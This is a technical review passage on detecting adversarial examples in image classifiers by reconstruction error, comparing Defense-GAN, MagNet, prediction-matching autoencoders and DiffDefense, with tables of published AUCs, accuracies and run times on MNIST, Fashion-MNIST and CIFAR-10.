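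More starting points (a larger R) should help because the detector keeps the best result. If each start independently has a 30% chance of leading to a good reconstruction, a single start fails for 70% of images, and ten starts all fail for 2.8%. That is still too many for a threshold with an FPR of 1%. If the failed searches have the highest clean scores, the threshold has to fall among those scores, and it may miss attacks that score well above the other clean images. Thirteen starts would bring the failures below 1% in this example, but some real images are harder to search for and would need many more.

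More steps (a larger L) reduce the excess from each start, but they may not keep a search from ending in a bad local minimum. They also let the generator reproduce more of the attack. In the flat case, gradient descent shrinks the remaining error along each direction of the range at a constant rate that depends on the direction. The error shrinks quickly in directions where a small change to the code greatly alters the image, and slowly in the others. Early steps therefore reproduce the strongest features, and later steps add weaker detail, including the part of the attack that lies in the range. This fits the finding by Samangouei and colleagues that classification of attacked images got worse beyond a certain L, which they attributed to the reconstruction retaining some of the adversarial noise.

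A more flexible model has a similar drawback even if the search is perfect. In the flat case, a random attack adds (784 − k)ε² to the error. At ε = 0.1, raising k from 100 to 700 reduces this from 6.8 to 0.84. The detector still improves if the extra dimensions reduce the variation among clean errors by more than they reduce the gap between clean and attacked errors. At k = 784 the generator can copy every image perfectly, so all scores are zero and the AUC is 0.5.

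### What the GAN guarantee leaves out

The convergence theorem behind Defense-GAN comes from Kabkab, Samangouei and Chellappa (2018), in *Task-Aware Compressed Sensing with Generative Adversarial Networks*. If G_t is the generator after t training steps, their theorem states that

average over clean images of (min over z of ‖G_t(z) − x‖) → 0 as t → ∞

The theorem assumes that both networks have enough capacity, that the judging network reaches its optimum before every update of the generator, and that each update improves the generator. Under these conditions, the distribution of generated images approaches that of real ones. If the generator assigns an image a positive probability density, some code produces exactly that image, so its distance from the nearest generated image is zero. The proof then shows that the remaining images contribute less and less to the average distance. Kabkab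 and colleagues concede that these conditions may be too strict in practice, because training the judging network to its optimum at every step might not be computationally feasible.

Even a small average distance would not ensure a low threshold. Suppose that 98% of clean images lie exactly in the range and 2% are at a distance of 5. The average distance is only 0.1, but a detector limited to an FPR of 1% needs a threshold of at least 25, the squared error of those 2%. It would miss any attack that adds less than 25 to the squared error of an image in the range.

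The proof is also hard to reconcile with the idea that images lie on a thin surface. It assumes that real and generated images have a probability density over the full pixel space, and so fill a region with volume in all 784 dimensions. A generator with a code of 100 numbers cannot fill such a region, because its range has no volume in pixel space. If it could, its range would typically also include the images immediately around clean ones, and it would reproduce lightly attacked images as perfectly as clean ones.

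### Attacked images inside the range

An attacked image that lies in the generator's range has a squared distance of zero from it, even if the classifier mislabels the image. Its reconstruction error therefore comes only from the search and may be tiny. Bora and colleagues reconstructed images generated from random codes almost perfectly, whereas real digits had a mean error of 3.9. If all attacked images were in the range and the search recovered them, almost every clean image would have a larger error than almost every attacked one, and the AUC would be close to 0. A detector that flags high errors could not catch these attacks without also flagging nearly all clean images.

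Stutz and colleagues constructed images of this kind. They trained a separate generative model for each class, encoded a test image, changed each number in its code by at most 0.3 to raise the classifier's loss, and decoded the result. The altered images differed from the originals in meaningful ways, such as a handwritten 8 losing its tail, whereas the changes made by ordinary attacks looked like random noise. These images were harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples, but they lay closer to the surface of clean images. Classifiers trained on more data made fewer mistakes on ordinary test images and resisted these attacks better. Stutz and colleagues therefore treat such examples as ordinary errors on images that could have come from the data. On this view, the remedy is a better classifier, because a detector would find nothing unusual in the images.

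Gilmer, Metz and colleagues found the same effect in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), using data whose geometry they knew completely. They trained a network to tell whether a point in 500 dimensions lay on a sphere of radius 1 or on one of radius 1.3. It made no mistakes on 20 million random test points. But when they started from random points on the inner sphere and searched along it for errors, they found them an average of only 0.18 away. The closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. A reconstruction model that represented both spheres exactly would give these misclassified points a score of zero, the same as every clean point, so the AUC would be 0.5.

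Gilmer and colleagues also proved that the average distance to the nearest error on the inner sphere is at most of the order of Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, where p is the accuracy on that sphere, n is the number of dimensions, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the function Φ used in the normal model. With an accuracy of 99% in 500 dimensions, this is about 0.10. The bound applies to any classifier, because in high dimensions most points on a sphere are close to any region that covers even a small share of its surface. They conclude that, for this dataset, adversarial examples have no characteristic that could identify them as tampered with.

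The argument is much weaker for handwritten digits, which are not uniformly spread over spheres. The same paper constructs a hypothetical set of errors on MNIST that covers 1% of the digits but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from them. An ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. The geometry of MNIST therefore does not force errors to be as close as they are in practice.

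Researchers have a similar dispute over more general theorems. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, derived upper limits on the robustness of every classifier when a smooth generative model produces the data. *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (2020) estimated such limits for generated images and found them far above the robustness of the best existing classifiers. It concludes that the claim that adversarial examples are inevitable does not apply to real image distributions. Attacks inside a generator's range may still exist for a particular classifier, and Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, found some by searching the generator's latent codes.

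The range can also contain images that resemble no real data. Jang, Jha and Jha (2019), in *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses*, trace this to a mismatch in topology. Handwritten threes and eights may form separate surfaces, but a typical GAN draws its codes from a single connected cluster. A continuous generator keeps that cluster connected, so if it produces both digits, it must also produce a bridge of intermediate images between them. They prove that if a continuous generator's codes come from fewer clusters than the data has separate parts, it will produce some points that are unlikely under the data distribution. A reconstruction detector would give such a point a score near zero. The classifier's label also has to change somewhere along the bridge, although an attacker can exploit this only if the bridge passes close enough to a clean image.

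Jang and colleagues experimented on three sets of points in the plane, including one shaped like two interlocking half-moons. They moved each point 0.2 away from its curve, reconstructed it, and measured the distance from the reconstruction to the original point. On the half-moons, this distance averaged 0.65 when the model had too few clusters of codes, because some searches started on the wrong moon and stayed there, while others ended between the moons. A model with one cluster per moon reduced the average to 0.15. These distances measure how well purification works rather than detection, and the experiments did not include images. But a search that settles on the wrong moon would also raise the detection score of a clean point.

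To move a clean image into the range, an attacker has to change it by at least its distance d. For a digit with an error of 3.9, that means a perturbation of length 2 or more, which is longer than the 1.36 of an average Carlini-Wagner attack but far shorter than a full FGSM step at ε = 0.3. A cap on the change to each pixel may still rule this out if the nearest image in the range differs strongly in a few places. The attacker only needs to get the score below θ while keeping the wrong label, which is possible without reaching the range.

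## Experiments with GAN reconstruction: search effort and attack strength

The geometric argument suggests that detection should improve as ε grows and as the search gets better. The size of the improvement depends on the spread of real reconstruction errors, which has to be measured in experiments. Samangouei and colleagues measured the effects of both ε and search effort in a 2018 paper mainly about purification. They varied the number of gradient steps L, the number of starting points R and the attack's ε, and drew an ROC curve for each setting.

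### The algorithm and the test

Their generator comes from a Wasserstein GAN, a variant that they chose because its training is more stable. In an ordinary GAN, the judging network D estimates the probability that an image is real. In a Wasserstein GAN it gives each image an unrestricted score, and the two networks compete over the difference between the average scores:

min over G, max over D of [ average of D(x) over real images − average of D(G(z)) over random codes ]

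Samangouei and colleagues trained D to widen this difference and G to narrow it, using clean images without their labels. The detector scores each incoming image by its distance from the closest of its R reconstructions.

The software that Samangouei and colleagues published also has a learning rate for the search, which controls how far each gradient step moves the latent code. Their paper does not vary it. A search with L = 400 at one learning rate may reduce the reconstruction error no more than a search with L = 200 at another, so the results for L do not carry over directly to other implementations.

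The attacker in the detection test cannot look inside the classifier but can ask it for labels. Starting from 150 images, the attacker makes synthetic variations, has the classifier label them, and trains a substitute network on the labeled images. The substitute is a fully connected network, simpler than the convolutional classifier. The attacker then applies FGSM to the substitute to produce an attacked version of every test image.

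Samangouei and colleagues computed the reconstruction error of each test image and of its attacked version, on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST. Both groups contain the same pictures, so a difference in error can't come from the attacked group having odder pictures to begin with. The alarm score depends only on the image and the generator, so the classifier affects the result only through the direction of the perturbation.

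### Starting points and gradient steps

Samangouei's 2018 dissertation, *Machine Learning of Facial Attributes Using Explainable, Secure, and Generative Adversarial Networks*, has a chapter on the same experiment that gives the areas under the ROC curves. The table sorts the results for ε = 0.3 by the total number of gradient steps, L × R.

| L | R | Total steps | AUC, MNIST | AUC, Fashion-MNIST |
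|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.836 | 0.794 |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 0.922 | 0.876 |
| 25 | 10 | 250 | 0.973 | 0.935 |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 0.982 | 0.945 |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 0.985 | 0.954 |
| 400 | 10 | 4,000 | 0.999 | 0.983 |
| 800 | 10 | 8,000 | 1.0 | 0.987 |

With a single start of 100 steps, the detector puts about 16% of pairs of clean and attacked digits in the wrong order. Five starts of the same length reduce this to 1.8%. Samangouei and colleagues conclude that restarts strongly affect both the true and false positive rates.

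The table supports using more starts rather than longer searches most clearly when the budget is small. Ten starts of 25 steps do much better than two starts of 100 steps on both datasets, for only 50 more steps in total. With 500 steps in total, ten short searches are only slightly better than five longer ones. This fits the earlier account of search error, in which another start can avoid a poor local minimum that more steps may not escape.

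With ten starts, more steps (L) still help. On MNIST, the AUC rises from 0.973 at L = 25 to 0.999 at L = 400, and rounds to 1.0 at both L = 800 and L = 1600. On Fashion-MNIST, it improves more slowly and never reaches 1.0. Differences in the third decimal mean little. For example, the Fashion-MNIST AUC was 0.985 at L = 200 and 0.983 at L = 400.

These sweeps all use ε = 0.3, which is a serious limitation. An attack of that size is so easy to detect on MNIST that the AUC soon has no room to improve. The experiment doesn't test whether 1,600 steps would help or hurt against a faint attack, where a defender most needs help.

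### Attack size

Samangouei and colleagues ran the sweep over ε with ten starts, using L = 400 on MNIST and L = 200 on Fashion-MNIST. The next table lists the AUCs and the accuracy of a classifier that receives only the reconstruction of the attacked image. The accuracies come from searches with L = 400 on both datasets.

| ε | AUC, MNIST | Accuracy after purification, MNIST | AUC, Fashion-MNIST | Accuracy after purification, Fashion-MNIST |
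|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.914 | 98.6% | 0.775 | 88.4% |
| 0.15 | 0.975 | 98.4% | 0.884 | 82.7% |
| 0.20 | 0.989 | 97.7% | 0.940 | 74.9% |
| 0.25 | 0.998 | 96.4% | 0.969 | 63.8% |
| 0.30 | 0.999 | 93.1% | 0.985 | 51.3% |

Samangouei and colleagues note that very small values of ε make attacks difficult to detect at low false positive rates. Under the normal model, if clean and attacked errors had equal spreads, an AUC of 0.914 would correspond to a TPR of about 35% at 1% FPR, and an AUC of 0.775 to about 10%. These figures are rough, since unequal spreads would change them.

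Detection also improves more slowly with ε than in the flat-range calculation, where tripling ε multiplies the gap between the average clean and attacked errors by nine. Under the equal-spread normal model, the MNIST AUCs imply a gap of 1.9 standard deviations at ε = 0.1 and 4.4 at ε = 0.3, which is only 2.3 times as large. On Fashion-MNIST the factor is 2.9. Perhaps attacked errors become more variable as the attack grows, which the calculation did not include. Real errors may also be too skewed for the normal model to recover the gap from an AUC. We cannot tell which explanation is right from the AUCs alone.

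At ε = 0.3, Fashion-MNIST has a lower AUC than MNIST even when both searches use L = 400 steps, so the choice of L does not fully explain the difference between the datasets. Clothes vary more in texture than digits do, and a clean image of a shirt gets a high reconstruction error if the generator fails to reproduce its pattern.

### The same search used for purification

In the table, accuracy and AUC move in opposite directions. At ε = 0.3, an attack on a clothing image nearly always raises the score but still causes a misclassification about half the time.

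The number of steps also affects the two uses differently. The following figures are for MNIST with ε = 0.3, ten starts, and a classifier trained on reconstructions.

| L | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 92.7% | 79.6% |
| 50 | 95.7% | 85.2% |
| 100 | 97.3% | 89.5% |
| 200 | 98.6% | 92.1% |
| 400 | 98.7% | 93.3% |
| 800 | 99.3% | 93.2% |
| 1600 | 99.6% | 90.8% |

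Clean accuracy keeps rising, but accuracy on attacked images peaks at around L = 400 to 800 and then falls, because the search begins to reproduce the attack's changes to the image. The drop is about 2.5 points, well above the variation of roughly half a point that Samangouei and colleagues report for these figures. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy on attacked images rises from 40% at L = 25 to 55% at L = 800, then falls to 53% at L = 1600, but this drop is no larger than the reported variation.

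At L = 1600 on MNIST, the purifier has passed its peak performance, but the detector still has an AUC of 1.0. This is because the detector measures the part of the perturbation that the generator failed to copy, while the purifier's classifier is affected only by the part the generator did copy.

Suppose that an attack adds 31 to the squared error of a digit, as the flat-range calculation predicted for ε = 0.3 with half the pixels unable to move. If the longer search reproduces a further tenth of that, the gap falls by about 3, leaving most of the signal for detection. That tenth may still be enough to change the label, because it lies inside the generator's range, where movement can turn one digit into another. The extra steps also bring clean reconstructions closer to their originals, which lowers the threshold needed for detection. The trade-off could be different for a faint attack, because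 a gap of only 3 or 4 can't shrink much before the attack becomes hard to detect.

More restarts improved purification across the range Samangouei and colleagues tried. With L = 100 on MNIST, accuracy on clean digits rose from 70% with one start to 98% with ten and 99.7% with twenty. On attacked digits, it rose from 53% to 90% and then 95%. Twenty starts of 100 steps gave higher accuracy on attacked digits than any result in the table above, including ten starts of 1,600 steps, which take eight times as many steps in total.

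These clean accuracies also suggest that starting points don't fail independently. With one start, 30% of clean digits get the wrong label. If failures were independent, this would fall to 9% with two starts and 0.2% with five, but the measured rates are 14% and 5%. The classifier's own mistakes explain little of the difference, since only 0.3% of labels are wrong with twenty starts. Some digits must be hard to reconstruct from almost any starting point, and the detector's threshold has to account for them to keep the false alarm rate low.

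Samangouei and colleagues also tested purification on other pairs of classifier and substitute. At ε = 0.3, with L = 200 and R = 10, the classifiers trained on reconstructions were correct on 88% to 94% of attacked digits, compared with 21% to 81% for undefended classifiers. On Fashion-MNIST the range was 37% to 59%, compared with 21% to 51% without a defence. Where undefended accuracy was 81%, the attack failed on most images.

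The paper's white-box results are suspicious because they are better than its black-box results. On MNIST, one classifier kept 98.8% accuracy against white-box FGSM but only 91% to 93% against FGSM images made on substitute models. On Fashion-MNIST, the same classifier kept 88% in the white-box test and 48% to 59% in the black-box test. An attacker who knows the classifier could still send the images made on substitutes, so the white-box figures cannot be the worst case. Later attacks designed around the defence did more damage.

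### Running time

Search time grows in proportion to L. Samangouei reports an average reconstruction time on one NVIDIA GeForce GTX TITAN X graphics card of 0.09 seconds for L = 25 with ten starts, 0.34 seconds for L = 100 and 0.68 seconds for L = 200. At that rate, L = 400 would take about 1.4 seconds and L = 1600 more than 5 seconds.

Extra restarts add much less time than extra steps because the card can run restarts in parallel. With L = 200, increasing the number of starts from one to twenty raises the time only from 0.54 to 0.83 seconds. A defender with a fixed time limit and a parallel processor should usually add starts before adding steps, at least until the AUC stops improving.

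The 2018 paper considers these times acceptable for most applications, but Samangouei's dissertation calls speed the method's main challenge and suggests having a neural network guess a good starting code for gradient descent. Times also vary widely between implementations. *Btech thesis report on adversarial attack detection and purification* (2022) reports 2.8 seconds per image for L = 100 and R = 10, about eight times the original figure. Its own detector, a variational autoencoder that needs no search, takes 0.17 seconds.

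### Missing comparisons

An AUC of 0.999 shows that clean digits and digits attacked with FGSM at ε = 0.3 have clearly different reconstruction errors, but telling them apart may not require a GAN. A full FGSM step turns much of an MNIST digit's black background grey, so a rule that counts grey pixels might also catch these attacks. Samangouei and colleagues did not compare their detector with any such rule.

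The experiments also had no control group of images with random noise of the same size as the adversarial perturbations. Without one, it is hard to know whether the detector responds to attacks in particular or to any departure from a clean picture. This matters in practice because cameras add noise to ordinary images.

The ROC curves cover one attack, made on one substitute model for one classifier. Later papers tested colour photographs and attacks that minimise their perturbation, the two cases that should be harder according to the geometric argument.

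### Later tests on digits and clothes

In a follow-up involving two of the original researchers, *Invert and Defend*, Lin, Samangouei and colleagues (2019) trained a network to guess the code behind an image and started the gradient descent from that guess, much as the dissertation had suggested. They compared this method, InvGAN, with Defense-GAN as a detector, using attacks made directly on the classifier rather than on a substitute.

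They also changed the score, arguing that squared pixel error is a poor measure of how different two images are. They passed the image and its reconstruction through the classifier and measured the distance between the two outputs of its second-to-last layer. Their AUCs therefore do not come from a strict replication of the 2018 test.

| Attack and dataset | AUC, Defense-GAN | AUC, InvGAN |
|---|---|---|
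| FGSM, ε = 0.3, MNIST | 0.988 | 0.999 |
| Carlini-Wagner, MNIST | 0.966 | 0.988 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.3, Fashion-MNIST | 0.956 | 0.993 |
| Carlini-Wagner, Fashion-MNIST | 0.775 | 0.854 |

The results for FGSM are close to the original ones. Carlini-Wagner attacks are slightly harder to detect on digits and much harder on clothes, as one would expect from their smaller perturbations. Lin and colleagues found the same opposition between purification and detection as in the 2018 figures.

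*Detecting Adversaries, yet Faltering to Noise?* (2021) reports less favourable results from rerunning Defense-GAN on MNIST. The AUC was only 0.77 for FGSM and 0.65 for PGD, but 0.94 for Carlini-Wagner and 0.92 for DeepFool. A smaller ε or a poor search could explain the low FGSM figure, since searching from a single start gave only 0.836 in the original experiment.

The order is harder to explain, because Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool normally make smaller changes than FGSM. A high confidence setting might explain the Carlini-Wagner result, but not DeepFool's. *Btech thesis report on adversarial attack detection and purification* found the opposite order, with FGSM results comparable to the original and considerably weaker detection of other attacks. Lin and colleagues also found FGSM easier to detect than Carlini-Wagner. Most of the evidence therefore favors the geometric prediction, but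 the three tests differ in too many ways to settle the question.

The 2021 paper did include the missing control, random noise. Defense-GAN had an AUC of 0.52 on it, so noisy digits scored hardly higher than clean ones. This suggests that noise would cause few extra false alarms, though how strongly depends on how much noise was added. A detector that barely responds to noise would also do badly against faint attacks with no preferred direction.

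### Colour images

In the 2018 paper, Samangouei and colleagues tested only purification on colour photographs. They classified 64-by-64-pixel CelebA faces as male or female. With L = 200 and just two starts, accuracy was 91% to 93% against FGSM at ε = 0.3 and 75% to 82% against Carlini-Wagner. Classification with two labels is easy for a purifier because a reconstruction can get many details of a face wrong without changing the predicted label.

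Lin and colleagues tested detection on colour images with ε = 8/255, or about 0.03. Defense-GAN's AUC for FGSM was 0.88 on CelebA and 0.65 on CIFAR-10. For Carlini-Wagner, it was 0.73 on CelebA and 0.68 on CIFAR-10. Starting the search from the network's guess raised the CIFAR-10 AUCs to 0.81 for FGSM and 0.84 for Carlini-Wagner.

Starting the search from a guess seems to produce this gain by leading the search towards an image of the right kind of object, rather than by making closer copies. With a simpler generator on CIFAR-10, the search from a guess had a mean squared error of 0.08 per value, compared with 0.03 for plain gradient descent. Yet a classifier labelled 59% of its copies correctly, compared with 44% of those from plain gradient descent. Getting the kind of object right matters for a score based on the classifier's features, but a detector that used pixel error might not benefit.

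Pixel error can barely separate attacked images from clean ones on CIFAR-10, because the attack is small compared with the variation among clean images. The clean error was 0.03, with a reported variation of 0.02. A full FGSM step at ε = 8/255 has a mean squared size of about 0.001 per value, or 0.004 if pixel values run from −1 to 1. Even if the generator copied none of the attack, the average gap between clean and attacked errors would be at most a fifth of the spread among clean images. For a gap that large, the normal model gives an AUC of about 0.56.

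Wang, Miller and Kesidis (2021), in *Anomaly Detection of Adversarial Examples using Class-conditional Generative Adversarial Networks*, measured pixel error directly and got a similar result. Their generator takes a class label as well as a code, and the detector uses it to rebuild the image as a member of the class the classifier chose. If an attack has made the classifier mistake a 6 for a 7, the generator has to approximate the 6 with a 7, which should leave a large error. This ought to make detection easier than in Defense-GAN.

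They report the area under the ROC curve only for false positive rates below 20%, on the grounds that nobody would use a detector with a higher rate. A perfect detector scores 0.2 on this measure, and random flagging scores 0.02. They count only attacks that produced the wrong label the attacker wanted.

| Attack | Partial area, MNIST | Partial area, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM (ε = 0.2 on MNIST, 0.05 on CIFAR-10) | 0.161 | 0.020 |
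| Carlini-Wagner, low confidence | 0.152 | 0.025 |
| Carlini-Wagner, high confidence | 0.153 | 0.018 |

Dividing the area by 0.2 gives the average TPR over this range of false positive rates. For FGSM, this average is 81% on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10, the same as flagging images at random. Wang and colleagues attribute the failure on CIFAR-10 to the variety of pictures within each class. Their generator copied clean digits accurately but not clean colour photographs, so a high error on CIFAR-10 did not indicate an attack.

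Purification also failed on CIFAR-10. When Wang and colleagues ran Defense-GAN on attacked images that their best detector had caught, it recovered the right label for 92% of the MNIST digits but only 21% of the CIFAR-10 pictures. Replacing the GAN with pix2pix, a network that translates one image directly into another, raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 85%. A better model of colour images can evidently improve purification, but it would help detection only if it did not also reproduce the perturbation.

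## Experiments with autoencoders and diffusion models

On small colour photographs, the GAN detector was close to chance because the GAN reconstructed even clean images badly. An autoencoder or a diffusion model might reconstruct clean photographs more accurately, which would make an attack easier to detect, but it might also reproduce the attack's changes to the image. In most experiments that test this, the attacker knows the classifier but ignores the detector.

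### MagNet's two kinds of detector

Meng set the thresholds of MagNet's L1 and L2 reconstruction error detectors using only clean images. On MNIST, each detector may wrongly flag at most 0.1% of the validation images, so together they wrongly flag at most 0.2%.

Attacks that leave a small reconstruction error escape both detectors. For CIFAR-10, Meng therefore added detectors that run the classifier twice, on the image and on its reconstruction, and compare the two sets of class probabilities, P and Q. The score is the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

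JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½ (P + Q)

KL(P ‖ M) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the sum of P log(P/M) over the classes. The score is 0 if the two predictions agree exactly and log 2, about 0.69, if they have no class in common. For example, if there are two classes and the classifier gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for the image but 0.2 and 0.8 for its reconstruction, the score is 0.28, even if the pixels hardly differ.

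When a classifier is very confident, large changes in its raw scores barely change its probabilities. If one class leads another by 10 points in the raw scores, its probability is already 0.99995, and a lead of 30 points gives almost the same probability. Meng divides the raw scores by a "temperature" before converting them to probabilities. At a temperature of 10, the two leads give 0.73 and 0.95, so a drop in confidence after reconstruction becomes visible.

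The CIFAR-10 version combines an L1 error detector, which may flag up to 0.5% of clean images, with two divergence detectors at temperatures of 10 and 40, which may flag up to 1% each. Images that pass the detectors go through an autoencoder called the reformer, and the classifier labels the reformer's output. The table gives the share of attacked images that the system either rejects or labels correctly.

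| Attack | MNIST, no defence | MNIST, MagNet | CIFAR-10, no defence | CIFAR-10, MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (ε = 0.01 on MNIST, 0.05 on CIFAR-10) | 91.1% | 100% | 40.5% | 100% |
| Repeated gradient steps, L2 length up to 0.5 | 86.7% | 99.2% | 6.6% | 83.3% |
| DeepFool | 19.1% | 99.4% | 4.5% | 93.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 0% | 99.5% | 0% | 93.7% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L∞ | 0% | 99.8% | 0% | 83.0% |
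| Carlini-Wagner, L0 (fewest pixels) | 0% | 92.0% | 0% | 77.5% |

The FGSM result on MNIST is much less impressive than it looks, because the undefended classifier already gets 91.1% of those images right. The CIFAR-10 results are more informative. There, MagNet stops all FGSM attacks at ε = 0.05 and 83% of attacks with an L2 length of 0.5. A full FGSM step at that ε has a squared length of about 7.7 over the 3,072 colour values, about thirty times that of the other attack. The higher success rate against the larger perturbation fits the geometric account, although the figures do not separate the effect of the detectors from that of the reformer.

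The defence also lowers accuracy on clean images, from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10. False alarms at the chosen thresholds can explain at most 2.5 points of the 3.8-point drop on CIFAR-10, so the reformer must also make the classifier mislabel some images it would otherwise have labelled correctly.

Meng also varied the confidence setting of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which controls how confidently the classifier must assign the wrong label. Raising it makes the perturbation larger. On CIFAR-10, the reformer handles low-confidence attacks and the detectors handle high-confidence ones, but their combined success rate falls at intermediate confidence levels, where the perturbation is too large for the reformer to remove and too small for the detectors to flag. Comparing predictions before and after reconstruction may not help much in this range, because an attack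 that survives reconstruction can produce the same wrong label both times. Meng's system still stopped more than 80% of attacks at every confidence level.

### Attacks that change few pixels

An attacker can exploit the dip without knowing that MagNet exists. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, used the elastic-net attack, which adds a second penalty to Carlini-Wagner:

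minimise c × (penalty for failing to fool the classifier) + ‖δ‖² + β × (sum of the absolute pixel changes)

With β = 0, this is the Carlini-Wagner attack. With a larger β, the algorithm cancels any pixel change of β or less at each step and shrinks the others by β. The resulting perturbation leaves unimportant pixels unchanged and is concentrated in those that affect the label.

At its best setting, the elastic-net attack got past MagNet on 90.2% of MNIST images and 80% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 10% and 52% for the Carlini-Wagner attack. These figures count only images that escape the detectors and are still misclassified after the reformer, so the detectors caught at most the remainder. On MNIST, the L1 and L2 error detectors together caught at most 9.8% of the elastic-net images.

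Lu and colleagues then strengthened the defence on MNIST. The next table gives the highest success rate of the elastic-net attack across all the settings they tried.

| MagNet on MNIST | Attacks that get through | Accuracy on clean digits |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with error detectors only | 90.2% | 99.1% |
| With two divergence detectors added | 55.6% | 97.8% |
| With wider autoencoders (256 filters instead of 3) | 94.3% | 99.2% |
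| With both changes | 66.3% | 97.6% |

Comparing predictions helped the most, but it lowered clean accuracy by more than one percentage point. Wider autoencoders improved the defence against Carlini-Wagner attacks but weakened it against elastic-net attacks, whose success rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 80% to 94%. A more flexible model evidently reconstructs some adversarial images better, as well as clean ones.

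It is less clear why sparse perturbations escape detection. They add little to an L1 error because most pixels stay the same, but that does not explain how they also get past the L2 detector. Lu and colleagues retrained the autoencoders on absolute error to rule out squared-error training as the cause, and the elastic-net attack still worked.

Lu and colleagues used Meng's published settings but could not reproduce the original results, so part of the weakness may come from their copies of the autoencoders. Plain Carlini-Wagner succeeded 52% of the time on CIFAR-10, far above the maximum of 20% implied by Meng's results. The difference between the two attacks is more reliable because both were tested on the same copies.

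### Comparing predictions instead of pixels

Meng's divergence detectors still use an autoencoder trained to reproduce pixels. Vacanti and Van Looveren (2020), in *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions*, argue that this is the wrong training objective. The attacker tries to change the classifier's output as much as possible while changing the input as little as possible, so an autoencoder that copies its input faithfully will also copy the perturbation.

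They drop the pixel error altogether. Their autoencoder learns to minimise

KL(M(x) ‖ M(AE(x)))

where M(x) is the classifier's list of class probabilities for an image and AE(x) is the autoencoder's output. The classifier itself stays fixed, and training uses only clean images. The output need not resemble the input, and for an attacked photograph it looks like noise at first glance. It only has to get the same prediction as a clean input would. Because the perturbation was tuned to the pixels around the original image, it tends to lose its effect when the autoencoder moves the image somewhere else. The same divergence then serves as the alarm score.

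The detector's AUC against Carlini-Wagner and SLIDE, an attack that limits the sum of absolute pixel changes, was 0.999 on MNIST and about 0.984 on Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.93 for Carlini-Wagner and 0.89 for SLIDE. Attacks from this family evaded MagNet's error detectors, so the MNIST result is encouraging, although the two studies used different attacks and networks.

Vacanti and Van Looveren also trained the same autoencoders on squared pixel error and compared how many attacked images each version of the defence labelled correctly. For Carlini-Wagner on MNIST, the results were nearly equal, at 98.9% for pixel training and 99.3% for prediction training. On CIFAR-10 with a strong classifier, pixel training reached only 16.5%, compared with 80.5% for prediction training. The pixel-trained result hardly changed from one attack to another, which suggests that the classifier could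 not recognise the pixel-trained autoencoder's reconstructions regardless of the attack. These figures measure corrected labels, so they don't show that pixel training would lower the AUC by a similar amount.

A prediction score responds to damage that makes the classifier mislabel an image, whether or not the damage was deliberate. When Vacanti and Van Looveren tested photographs degraded by noise, blur and changes of brightness, images that the classifier now mislabeled scored on average 2.9 to 5.9 times as high as those it still labeled correctly. The score is therefore useful for catching wrong labels, but a defender who uses it to detect tampering will get false alarms from photographs taken with bad cameras.

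*Nowhere to Hide* (2022) adapts the prediction score to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. With so many classes, the divergence score no longer separates the predictions clearly, so the detector only checks whether the autoencoder changes the predicted label. The score is either 0 or 1, so the ROC curve has a single point between its two corners, and the defender cannot trade missed attacks against false alarms by moving a threshold. The false positive rate is the share of clean photographs whose label changes when the autoencoder copies them.

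### DiffDefense

Diffusion models make better pictures than the early GANs and are more stable to train. Silva and colleagues use one in DiffDefense, which adjusts the model's starting noise, whereas Defense-GAN adjusts a latent code. In each round, they denoise the starting noise into a picture, then take one gradient step on the noise to bring the picture closer to the suspect image.

The experiments use five rounds and five starting points. They run fewer denoising steps than the diffusion model's full schedule because accuracy stops improving before the schedule ends. Extra starting points matter much less here than for Defense-GAN. Going from one to five raised accuracy on attacked digits from 87.8% to 90.0%, whereas Defense-GAN's search did very poorly with a single start.

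| Method (MNIST, FGSM at ε = 0.3) | Rounds (L) | Starts (R) | Seconds per image | Accuracy on attacked digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense-GAN | 25 | 10 | 0.086 | 80.0% |
| Defense-GAN | 100 | 10 | 0.338 | 89.1% |
| Defense-GAN | 200 | 10 | 0.675 | 91.6% |
| DiffDefense | 5 | 1 | 0.280 | 87.8% |
| DiffDefense | 5 | 5 | 0.280 | 90.0% |

DiffDefense uses five rounds where Defense-GAN uses 200, but each DiffDefense round runs the whole chain of denoising steps and takes about 0.056 seconds, roughly 17 times as long as a Defense-GAN round. DiffDefense is therefore only 2.4 times as fast as the 200-round search, which is slightly more accurate, and 1.2 times as fast as the 100-round search, which is slightly less accurate. These figures may overstate its speed advantage, because Silva and colleagues ran DiffDefense on a TITAN Xp, while the Defense-GAN times agree with those Samangouei measured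 in 2018 on an older GTX TITAN X.

For detection, Silva and colleagues compare the errors of clean and attacked images after the same number of rounds. They report AUCs between 0.99 and 1 for five attacks: FGSM, PGD, a version of PGD that averages gradients over random transformations, AutoAttack (a combination of several strong attacks), and Square Attack (which changes random square patches and needs no gradients). None of these attacks targets the reconstruction. Silva and colleagues call an attack "white-box" when the attacker knows the classifier.

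They show DeepFool and the elastic-net attack separately, with ROC curves for several numbers of denoising steps, and give the range of 0.99 to 1 only for the other five attacks. This is probably because DeepFool and the elastic-net attack keep their perturbations small, whereas FGSM and PGD could use the full ε of 0.3. DeepFool and elastic-net images are therefore closer to clean ones, which makes the difference in error harder to distinguish from the ordinary variation between digits.

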